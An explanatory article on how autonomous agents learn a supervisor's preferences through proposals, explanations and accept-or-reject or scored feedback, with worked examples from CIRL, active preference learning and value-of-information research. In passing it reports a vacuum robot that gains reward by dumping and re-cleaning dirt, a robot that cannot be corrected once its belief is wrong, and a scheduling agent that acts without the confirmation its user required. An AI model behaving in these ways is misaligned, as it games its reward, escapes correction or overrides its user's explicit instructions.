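# How autonomous agents use proposals and explanations to get feedback from people during joint tasks

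## The exchange between an agent and its supervisor

An autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that chooses and carries out its own actions without a person directing each one. Many agents work with a person who knows the purpose of the task and leaves the agent to carry it out. In one common arrangement, the agent shows that person a plan before acting on it, explains its reasons, and uses the person's response to work out what they want. Robotics researchers formalized this arrangement mathematically in the 2010s. Companies now offer a version of it in coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write and change software.

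Suppose three robots must cross ground that may hold bombs. They can sense their surroundings, plan routes and move, but they do not know how their supervisor, the person in charge of them, would trade off speed, safety and cost. People are bad at specifying such trade-offs in advance. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Li, Shi and colleagues note in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that people often cannot state their true goals explicitly. The supervisor cannot simply drive the robots either, since that would mean controlling three machines at once across ground that only the machines can see.

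The agent and its supervisor exchange messages in rounds. In each round, the agent uses its sensor data to form a candidate plan. It shows the supervisor this plan (the proposal), often with some account of the plan's reasons, benefits, drawbacks or uncertainties (the explanation). The supervisor replies with either a verdict, which is only accept or reject, or, in some systems, scored feedback, which is a rating on a scale. The agent then revises its estimate of what the supervisor cares about, acts on the revised estimate, and starts the next round from the resulting situation.

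The agent gives the supervisor far more information than it gets back. A proposal can be a route across dozens of map squares, and it can also reveal the agent's priorities. If every proposed route avoids suspicious devices, the supervisor can tell that the agent puts little weight on inspecting them. In an explanation, the agent can state that weight directly, along with what it expects to lose by following the plan. The supervisor's verdict conveys at most one bit, the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and less when the agent had reason to expect one answer over the other.

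*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such limited answers slow learning. A program learned to sort words into positive and negative by questioning simulated annotators, whose answers were modelled on human data. To reach 75% accuracy, it needed 1,310 questions with yes-or-no labels, 468 when the annotator picked out and labelled one word from a list of four, and 191 when the annotator ranked all four. Real people take about 4.4, 6.5 and 17.3 seconds to answer these questions, so the totals would be roughly 95, 51 and 55 minutes. Yes-or-no labels therefore take the most time overall, even though each one is the quickest to give. When people judge a plan instead of a word, reading it probably takes longer than answering, which strengthens the case for getting more information from each answer.

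### The Scout Exploration Game

In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a game that includes only the essential parts of the cycle. A human commander, the supervisor, works with three robot scouts on a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts must find a safe path from their base in the bottom right corner to the upper left. Each tile may hold a device, and its contents stay hidden until a scout comes close enough to see them.

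Besides reaching the far corner, the scouts have four goals along the way: saving time, investigating circuits that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold bricks. Before play begins, the commander receives a mission that assigns each goal a percentage, with the four summing to 100%. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven missions. Four have a single dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except collecting gold. The scouts never see the percentages and begin by giving each goal 25%.

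In every round of communication, each of the three scouts makes one proposal, which the commander accepts or rejects. The eight possible combinations of verdicts carry at most three bits of information. A scout follows an accepted proposal until it finishes or an unseen obstacle stops it. After a rejection, the scout cannot make another proposal that round. Instead, the team updates its estimate of the percentages, and the scout follows a new plan that the commander has not approved. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule because, if scouts could keep proposing until the commander accepted, the commander would in effect be controlling them remotely. Under this rule, a rejection helps only if the team uses it to improve its estimate.

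The designers estimate that the scouts' planning problem has a game tree of about 10^126 positions, compared with 10^123 for chess. The stakes are low because the scouts always reach the far corner eventually, so the game tests whether they learn the commander's priorities but reveals little about whether a supervisor would stop a disaster.

### Features, value weights and belief

The four goals are the game's features. A feature is a measurable aspect of an outcome that the supervisor may care about, and the scouts can forecast each one by simulating a plan to its end. The percentages are the value weights, which represent how much each feature matters. A plan's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The figures below are invented, and every feature is on a scale from 0 to 1.

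| Feature | Supervisor's weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Circuits investigated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Tiles explored | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gold collected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Total with these weights** | | **0.61** | **0.53** |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **0.35** | **0.60** |

The supervisor prefers the direct route. Scouts that still give every goal a weight of 25% prefer the detour and will propose it. The supervisor and these scouts agree on the facts about the two routes and differ only on how much weight each goal should get.

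The agent's belief is its current estimate of those weights. A full belief gives a probability for every set of weights the supervisor might hold, but the scouts keep only the average. The average is enough for picking a plan, because when a score is a weighted sum, the plan with the best expected score is the one that scores best under the average weights. But it can leave out a good deal that matters for deciding what to ask. An agent that is certain the supervisor values speed and safety equally has the same average as one that thinks the supervisor cares about only one of them and has no idea which, yet the second agent has far more to gain from a question.

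### Noisy-rational choice

To learn from a verdict, the agent needs a theory of how people arrive at verdicts. The simplest is that they always choose the better option, but then a single slip would rule out the true weights for good. Most of this research assumes noisy-rational choice instead: people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual formula, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of choosing an option c as

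P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimisation. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the formula covers many kinds of feedback, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, once one identifies the options the person was choosing between. Because people judge a robot against what they expected of it, approval can be read as choosing what the robot did over what the person expected it to do, and disapproval as the reverse. On this reading, a rejection means that the robot's action was worse than the one the person had in mind, which doesn't necessarily make it bad.

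In the detour example, the agent might initially think the supervisor is equally likely to hold the time-heavy weights in the table or equal weights. It proposes the detour, and the supervisor, who has the direct route in mind, rejects it. With β at 10, a supervisor with time-heavy weights would reject the detour 69% of the time, and one with equal weights only 8% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, the agent should now put 90% on the time-heavy weights. The same rejection would raise that probability to only 54% with β at 1, but to almost 100% with β at 50.

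How strongly one rejection counts as evidence therefore depends on β, a number that the agent has to assume. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) presents theory and experiments in which overestimating β harms a robot's inferences more than underestimating it. This makes sense for verdicts, because an agent that sets β too high treats a tired or careless answer as a considered one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is useful but argues for richer models of how people decide with limited time and attention, since a single number cannot distinguish a supervisor who misread the map from one who hardly cared.

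### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The formal setting for the exchange is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined as a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both act in the same world and see each other's actions. At every step they receive the same reward, a number that depends on the state of the world, their actions, and parameters that describe the human's goals. In the simplest version, those parameters are the value weights. Only the human knows them, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over what they might be. In later work, this is called an assistance game.

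Because the human and the robot share the same reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, though the rules need not make either a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state of the world and its own belief, without the full record of past actions. The Scout Exploration Game has the same structure, except that the human can only give verdicts.

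The older method, plain inverse reinforcement learning, recovers a person's goals from recorded demonstrations of their work. It assumes an expert who performs the task as well as possible without considering any learner, which is often a poor way to teach. Yuan and colleagues point out that such recordings can be expensive or impossible to collect in military and medical settings. The program that learns from them also cannot ask about anything the recordings leave out.

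Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example about office supplies. A human makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. An expert who ignores what the robot will learn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that staples matter much more than paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Recordings of expert work would not include this choice. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of goals, demonstrations that the researchers computed for teaching also did better than expert ones on every measure.

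An agent can become impossible to correct if it interprets a person's live behaviour as if the person were acting alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot and a person who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. If the robot starts out assigning more than two-thirds probability to the wrong shape, and treats each block as the move of someone building alone, no block the person places will stop it from finishing the wrong shape.

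To teach well, a teacher must know what the learner currently believes. Earlier CIRL work on teaching assumed that the human had this knowledge. Li and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and model a human who has to estimate the robot's belief from its past actions. An agent that can give explanations can state its belief directly. Yuan and colleagues use explanations for this purpose, reasoning that a commander who knows where the scouts' estimate is wrong can give feedback that corrects it.

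CIRL describes the problem well, but solving it exactly is intractable in general because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. For years researchers worked with toy cases of about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant on a task with more than 10^400, helping to build houses in the block-building video game Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This assistant makes no proposals. It places blocks, and when the player breaks a wrong one, it infers the mistake and removes others like it. This works because a misplaced block is easy to undo. When mistakes are hard to undo, the supervisor has to correct the agent before it acts, and a proposal gives them the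 chance to do so.

Software is often such a case, and coding agents now use the same cycle. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, for example, the agent explores the existing code and drafts a plan for the user's approval before it edits anything. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, but only 3% of permission prompts, which ask them to approve a single action such as running a command. How much an agent learns from an answer therefore depends heavily on what it asks. At those rates, a decision on a plan can carry up to about 0.96 bits of information, and a decision on a permission prompt at most about 0.19.

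## Choosing what to propose and when to ask

An agent may show its supervisor a plan to get permission to carry out the option it judges best, or to learn about the supervisor's value weights from the verdict. These aims often conflict, because an agent that is already confident the supervisor will accept a plan learns very little from an acceptance.

### Expected information gain

The standard measure of how much a proposal would teach is its expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the verdict to reduce its uncertainty about the value weights. Uncertainty here means entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

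H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is one bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. For a proposal,

expected information gain = H(chance of acceptance) − average of H(chance of acceptance, given the weights).

The first term measures how unsure the agent is of the verdict. The second measures how unsure it would be even if it knew the weights; some uncertainty would remain because people do not always answer consistently. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights, so it measures how much the agent can expect to learn about them from the verdict.

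Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the supervisor mainly valuing speed, and 0.2 to the supervisor mainly valuing safety. It has two plans to choose from, with these invented figures:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a speed-minded supervisor accepts | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a safety-minded supervisor accepts | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Overall chance of acceptance | 0.86 | 0.34 |
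| Entropy of the verdict (bits) | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Average entropy given the weights (bits) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| **Expected information gain (bits)** | **0.03** | **0.25** |

Proposing plan B would give the agent about eight times as much information as proposing plan A. If the supervisor rejects B, the probability that they value speed rises from 0.80 to 0.97, and if they accept it, the probability falls to 0.47. With plan A, the probability would become 0.84 or 0.57, so the agent would still think speed more likely either way. But an agent that chose proposals only for the information they provide would propose B, which it expects the supervisor to reject two times in three.

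### Why the scouts propose their best plan

The scouts in the Scout Exploration Game always show the commander the plan that scores best on their current estimate of the weights. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule over maximizing information gain. They argue that the most informative proposal is usually also the most uncertain, so showing it can make the agent look unreliable and mislead the commander about the agent's priorities. The best-scoring plan reflects the scouts' current priorities, so a commander who sees that they are wrong can correct them.

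The experiment did not test this argument. The three groups of participants saw different amounts of explanation, but the scouts chose their proposals the same way for all of them. Trust also did not differ significantly between the groups, so the results cannot show whether this way of choosing proposals earns trust.

The rule also makes sense because a scout carries out any plan the commander accepts. In the example above, if the supervisor accepts plan B, there is still a 47% chance that they value speed and have accepted a poor plan by mistake. The agent would then do the task badly in exchange for the information it gained. The scouts also cannot calculate information gain, because that requires a probability for each set of weights and they keep only the average of their belief.

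### Questions that people can answer

In active preference learning, the agent chooses questions based on what it expects to learn from the answers, and usually asks a person to compare two possible behaviours. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied this to a simulated self-driving car. Their method generated pairs of driving trajectories so that each answer would rule out as much as possible of the range of weights the person might give to different features of driving. It learned these weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

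This criterion, called volume removal, can produce questions that nobody can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would cut the range in half, but the person can't tell these speeds apart. The paper also proves that a choice between two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under volume removal, although the answer would be random and teach the robot nothing. Information gain avoids this because its second term cancels the first when the person is as unsure of the answer as the robot is, so the question scores zero.

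Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people working with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

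This weakens part of the argument for the scouts' rule. A question is informative only if the agent is unsure of the answer, but the supervisor can already know it. Asking a question whose answer is obvious to the supervisor doesn't necessarily make the agent look confused, though it may still hide what the agent believes.

An agent can avoid that problem by saying what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. People who demonstrate a task tend to neglect some features, such as how close the mug comes to a person. The robot identifies the neglected features, treats its belief about them as blank, and picks pairs of trajectories by information gain. It can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it.

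In a study where 12 people answered ten questions per task, blanking the belief and naming the feature each helped the robot recover the right weights, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier and lowered the participants' workload. However, some participants disliked having to focus on one feature and wanted to balance them all, which the robot may need them to do. In simulations with one neglected feature, naming it improved the robot's performance at first but later made it worse, because the robot couldn't learn from the answers how to weigh that feature against the others.

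Merker and colleagues did not measure trust, so Yuan and colleagues' claim that informative questions make an agent look unreliable is still untested. Merker and colleagues also had participants compare simulated motions that no robot was about to perform, so a wrong answer did no immediate harm. Informative questions therefore seem best suited to the start of a task, when the agent has not committed to anything and has the most to learn. In simulation, Merker and colleagues' method outperformed standard active learning most in the first ten questions. Once the agent will carry out whatever the supervisor accepts, the case for proposing its best plan is much stronger.

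### Showing several plans instead of one

A supervisor's choice between two plans gives the agent at most one bit of information, as does a verdict on a single proposal. In practice, the choice can be more informative because the agent knows what the alternative was, whereas after a rejection it has to guess what the supervisor was comparing the proposal with.

Suppose the agent shows plans A and B side by side, and the supervisor would have judged each of them against the same expected plan. Under the noisy-rational formula, a speed-minded supervisor picks A 97% of the time and a safety-minded one only 21% of the time. The expected information gain from this choice is 0.39 bits, while separate verdicts on A and B would together yield at most 0.29 bits. The commander's three verdicts in the scout game are separate judgments rather than a comparison, because accepting one scout's plan does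 not mean rejecting another's.

Offering more plans raises the most information a single choice can give, to 1.58 bits for three plans and two bits for four, but the supervisor has to read every plan. A forced choice also shows only which plan the supervisor prefers, not whether any of them is good enough. Supervisors need a way to reject all the plans before the agent starts work, and a way to say they can't decide. When Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option, their simulated users gave fewer wrong answers.

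### Plans that the supervisor will understand

A verdict is only useful if the supervisor understands the plan. In *explicable planning*, the agent gives up some efficiency to produce a plan that makes sense to the person watching. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, choose the plan with the lowest total of

cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan that the person expects,

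where α sets how much being understood matters. Their example is a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs might be cheapest. The second term steers it away from that option.

People's expectations of an agent change as they watch it act, and the agent can plan for this. Hanni and Zhang (2021) call this approach *active explicable planning* in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*. The agent models how each action will change the observer's view of its situation, and prefers plans whose later steps will make sense given the earlier ones.

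In a test of this idea, sixty participants, 20 for each plan, watched a taxi follow one of three schedules for collecting four guests, with distant guests paying double. Participants had been led to expect light traffic, but the taxi had information that traffic was heavy. The most profitable schedule earned 5.2 points, but it alternated between distant and nearby guests, and the people watching it disagreed about the traffic. The schedule people would expect in light traffic collected only distant guests, lost 2.4 points and left observers with the wrong idea about the traffic. The active explicable schedule collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones. It earned 4.2 points, and the people who watched it came to realise that traffic was heavy. They also reported a lower workload than those who saw the most profitable schedule. They reported a lower workload than those who saw the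 expected schedule too, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.064).

These participants watched the taxi and did not accept or reject anything, so the study does not show that understandable plans lead to better verdicts, though there is good reason to expect that they would. A supervisor who thinks the roads are clear might reject a schedule that skips the best-paying guests. The agent would then conclude that the supervisor cares more about money than it had thought, when the supervisor was only wrong about the traffic. A plan that makes the traffic obvious prevents this mistake, but in the taxi example it lowers the score by one point.

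### Deciding whether to ask at all

Even a well-chosen question takes up the supervisor's time. In a robot study reported in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people took 27 seconds on average to answer a query. The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that earlier research found that when people are interrupted affects how well they do their tasks. Supervisors also give each question less attention when questions are frequent.

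In Bıyık and colleagues' method, the agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's information gain, and stops asking when no question has a positive total. But information gain doesn't measure how much an answer matters, so an agent could learn a great deal about a preference that makes no difference to what it should do.

Decision theory measures the benefit of a question by how much it improves the action that follows. The agent should ask when

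expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now > cost of asking.

The left-hand side is called the *value of information*. For the same agent as before, suppose plan A is worth 10 points to a supervisor who cares more about speed and 6 to one who cares more about safety, while plan B is worth 3 and 9. If the agent acts now, it should choose A, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 on average. If it first asks which the supervisor cares about more and gets a reliable answer, it can choose the better plan in either case, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. The value of information is therefore 0.6 points, and the agent should ask only if the interruption would lose fewer points than that.

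Now suppose that plan A might destroy a robot, which a safety-minded supervisor would count as −30 points. Without asking, the agent's best choice is then B, worth 4.2 points on average. Asking still raises the average to 9.8, so the question is now worth 5.6 points, although it provides the same 0.72 bits as before. In the original low-stakes case, a verdict on plan B would provide 0.25 bits but be worth nothing, because A would remain the better choice whether the supervisor accepted or rejected B.

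Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that remember their users' preferences, gives a version of the rule that accounts for this when every mistake is equally bad. The agent should ask when its chance of making a mistake without asking is greater than the chance that the answer is wrong plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. If the agent has a 20% chance of making a mistake and answers are wrong 5% of the time, asking is worthwhile when its burden is less than 15% of the harm from a mistake.

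Whether the agent should ask first also depends on whether the supervisor can correct it afterwards. In the low-stakes case above, the agent could go ahead with plan A and switch to B if the supervisor objected. Asking first would take a question every time, while acting first would take a correction only one time in five, so acting first is better as long as a correction takes less than five times as much effort as a question. This assumes that the mistake does no lasting damage, which would not be true of the plan that might destroy a robot.

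Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model agent, REVOIR, that makes this calculation and accounts for possible later corrections. REVOIR lists several guesses about what the user wants, predicts how each kind of user would answer a question, and estimates how much better it could then act. When answering ambiguous questions, a version based on information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. REVOIR was also the only method tested that needed less clarification overall once users could correct its answers. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think did not have this effect, because the model tended to ask fewer questions whether or not they would have helped.

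On simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. Asking fewer questions cannot explain that advantage by itself, but REVOIR had also seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it roughly matched the agent that always asked while asking one-eleventh as many questions, which is better evidence for REVOIR's rule for deciding when to ask.

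Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, report similar success in four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, where their version matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines. But the users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments were language models, which do not get annoyed by questions or lose trust when an agent acts without asking.

### How people react when an agent should have asked

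*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies those reactions in people. It introduces Proactivity-Gym, a set of simulated situations for testing agents that start work without being asked, and includes a study with 30 students and professionals familiar with such agents. The participants read accounts of an agent's behaviour over a week, imagined they were its user, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7.

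In one account, a user tells a scheduling agent to always get confirmation before adding a language review session or a reminder. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a 15-minute session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything.

Across the accounts, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about when to ask, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to respecting them. In accounts where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants rated the final action as highly appropriate (4.71).

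People minded unnecessary questions less than unauthorised actions. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent that did flawless work but ignored the user's wishes about asking, and one that followed those wishes but left something out. Participants chose the one that followed the user's wishes 68% of the time when the user wanted to approve actions first, but only 15% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. In the second case, they usually preferred the flawless agent even though it asked needless questions. Still, one participant lost trust in an agent that kept asking after the user had told it not to.

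These were reactions to written stories, and real users might be more forgiving of an agent that had saved them time. In the scheduling story the agent also broke an explicit instruction, so the loss of trust may have been due more to disobedience than to bad judgement about when to ask. Even so, the ask-or-act calculation is incomplete if it includes only the result and the disruption of asking. It would have favoured acting here, because the agent had chosen a good time and a calendar entry is easy to delete. To give the right answer, the calculation would also have to include the loss of trust from acting, or treat the user's instruction to ask as binding.

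## Learning from accept, reject and scores

After the supervisor answers, the agent has to turn the answer into new value weights. A verdict carries so little information that these weights depend heavily on what the agent assumes about the person who gave it. In the Scout Exploration Game, Yuan and colleagues had the scouts apply two assumptions, one after the other. The literal assumption is that the commander accepts proposals that look good and rejects those that don't. The pragmatic assumption is that the commander also chooses verdicts to correct the scouts' mistakes.

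### The literal update

For each proposal, the scouts forecast the game's four features for team plans that include it and for team plans that leave it out. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives a list of differences, d, which shows how much the proposal would add to each feature or take away from it. The scouts take the weighted sum of these differences and assume that

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × weighted sum of d)).

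This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The noisy-rational formula reduces to it when there are only two options, here going ahead with or without the proposal. The chance of acceptance is 50% when the proposal makes no difference overall, and it approaches 100% as the benefit grows.

The scouts then move the weights in the direction that most increases the probability of the verdict they received. Differentiating the logarithm of that probability gives the size of the step:

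- after an acceptance, add η × β × (1 − p) × d to the weights;
- after a rejection, subtract η × β × p × d from them.

Here p is the chance of acceptance that the scouts had calculated, and η, the learning rate, controls how far one verdict can move the weights. With three verdicts, the scouts add the three steps together. The new weights may no longer sum to 1, so the scouts replace them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that do, which is called a projection.

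Suppose the weights start at 0.25 each, β is 5 and η is 0.05, and a scout proposes a route that saves time but passes by some circuits and gold:

| | Time saved | Circuits investigated | Tiles explored | Gold collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the verdict | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference the proposal makes | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Weight after acceptance** | **0.33** | **0.17** | **0.27** | **0.23** |
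| **Weight after rejection** | **0.20** | **0.30** | **0.24** | **0.26** |

The weighted sum of the differences is −0.1, so the chance of acceptance is 0.38. If the commander accepts, the scouts add 0.05 × 5 × 0.62 = 0.156 times each difference, which gives (0.31, 0.16, 0.25, 0.22). These add up to 0.94, so the projection adds about 0.016 to each. If the commander rejects, the scouts instead subtract 0.05 × 5 × 0.38 = 0.094 times each difference.

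Acceptance moves the weights further because the scouts had given it a lower probability. Scouts that propose their best plan would seldom make a proposal like this one. The weight on exploring tiles also changes, although the proposal had no effect on tiles, but only because the projection keeps the sum of the weights fixed. When the other weights lose more than they gain, the weight on tiles rises to make up part of the difference. After one acceptance, the scouts would still give the same proposal only a 48% chance of being accepted if they made it again.

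### The pragmatic update

Someone who says they like warm coffee usually means that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said so. Yuan and colleagues use this example to show how people learn from what a speaker chose not to say, and they apply the same reasoning to verdicts. The scouts consider all eight combinations of verdicts that the commander could have given and work out where the literal update would have taken the weights in each case. They assume that the commander tends to choose the combination that brings the weights closest to the true ones:

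chance of an answer ∝ exp(−β₂ × squared distance from the true weights after that answer),

where β₂ measures how reliably the commander picks the best lesson. The scouts do not know the true weights, so they use the result of the literal update in their place. They then take a second step of

2 × β₂ × η² × (g for the answer received − average g over all possible answers),

where g is the literal step before multiplying by η, and the average uses the chances from the formula above.

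With β₂ at 20, the acceptance in the worked round would move the weights to (0.41, 0.09, 0.28, 0.22), and the rejection would move them to (0.12, 0.38, 0.22, 0.28). The second step roughly doubles the effect of the acceptance and almost triples that of the rejection. With only one proposal, the second step always points the same way as the literal step, so the pragmatic reading only raises the learning rate. With three proposals, it can also change the direction of the update by giving one verdict more influence relative to the others.

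A commander's verdict both teaches the scouts the commander's weights and decides whether the proposed plan is carried out, and these two purposes can require opposite verdicts. Suppose the commander's true weights are (0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20). The proposal's weighted sum is then −0.05, slightly worse than doing without it, so a commander who only judges the proposal will probably reject it. But the scouts rate it even lower, at −0.1, and accepting it would bring their weights closer to the true ones than rejecting it would. A commander who wants to teach should therefore accept, even though the scout will then carry out a plan that the commander would rather it didn't.

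The scouts' method comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which studied a teacher that picks one example at a time from a small random batch, typically of 20. An ordinary learner uses only the chosen example, while a teacher-aware learner also compares it with those the teacher passed over and shifts its parameters towards values that would make the choice sensible. The teacher-aware learner learned faster than the ordinary one in regression, image classification and inverse reinforcement learning, even when it could see only one of the unchosen examples. The paper also proves that it makes at least as much progress per step under certain conditions, chiefly that the chosen example is more useful than the runner-up.

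People then took over as teachers and had to teach a simulated learner which tiles on a 5 by 5 map were good, bad or neutral. At each step they picked the most helpful of ten arrows, given the learner's current estimate. Each person taught both kinds of learner, and the teacher-aware one learned significantly more on every map, though less than it did from a machine teacher. When the program picked arrows at random instead, the advantage disappeared, probably because the learner treated the random choices as deliberate. The harm comes from having the wrong model of the teacher, so the teacher doesn't strictly have to be helpful. A learner that correctly expected the least useful example every time could reverse the correction and still learn.

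### When supervisors are not teaching

An agent often cannot tell whether its supervisor is trying to teach it, so it matters which wrong guess does more damage. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot that tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching where a person walks. If it is allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to teach always takes the grass. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is simply going somewhere, becomes 67% confident that the grass is off limits, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain. That certainty is unjustified if the person wasn't thinking about the robot.

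Milli and Dragan prove that the literal guess is safer in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. They rank the four pairings from best to worst:

1. a pragmatic robot with a person who teaches;
2. a literal robot with a person who teaches;
3. a literal robot with a person who doesn't;
4. a pragmatic robot with a person who doesn't.

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal robot does. Second, a person paired with a literal robot does better by teaching, by definition. Third, the literal robot responds as well as possible to a person who isn't teaching, so no other robot can do better with that person.

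The ranking was then tested on data from an earlier experiment. Sixty people walked across a simulated grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the walker two points. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and also earned whatever the learner went on to score. Even from the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the tile values slightly, but not significantly, more accurately than the pragmatic robot. Only 70% of these would-be teachers fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just doing the task. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

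The two human studies conflict less than they appear to, because their conditions differed. In the arrow experiment, people chose from a short list, took the learner's current beliefs into account, and were told to pick the most helpful option. In the grid experiment, they had to invent a whole route without any feedback from the learner. A pragmatic reading is much more plausible under the arrow experiment's conditions. The scout game meets most of these, since the commander has only eight possible answers and, in some groups, sees explanations of what the scouts believe. But the commander must accept or reject plans that the scouts will carry out, and so has less freedom to teach. The scouts also used the same update for every group of participants, so the experiment cannot show whether the pragmatic step helped.

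Li and colleagues model a teacher who has to guess what the robot believes. They keep many candidate versions of the robot's belief and give more weight to those that best predict what the robot has just done. Even this method fails if β is too low, because the person's actions then look much the same whatever they value, and the robot never learns their values.

### What a score measures

A score can carry more information than an accept or reject, but the agent has to know what the score measures. Suppose an agent's usual plan is worth 4 points to the supervisor, the best possible plan is worth 9, and the agent proposes one worth 6. Researchers have built learning methods around three different ways of judging whether that proposal is good.

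Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the score as a complete judgement of the action. Their framework, TAMER, assumes that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects when giving a score. The agent therefore learns to predict only the score for each action in each situation, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would also add up future scores. It corrects its predictions using the scores it actually gets, and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. Under this reading, the proposal should get a 6 regardless of what the agent usually does.

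People's scores for an action can depend on how the agent behaved earlier. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly for some people, acceptably for others and well for the rest. In the third, it took the same acceptable but roundabout route for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step in that round an average of +9.8 if they had seen it behave badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well.

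MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that a score measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour, which reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage*:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the agent currently does.

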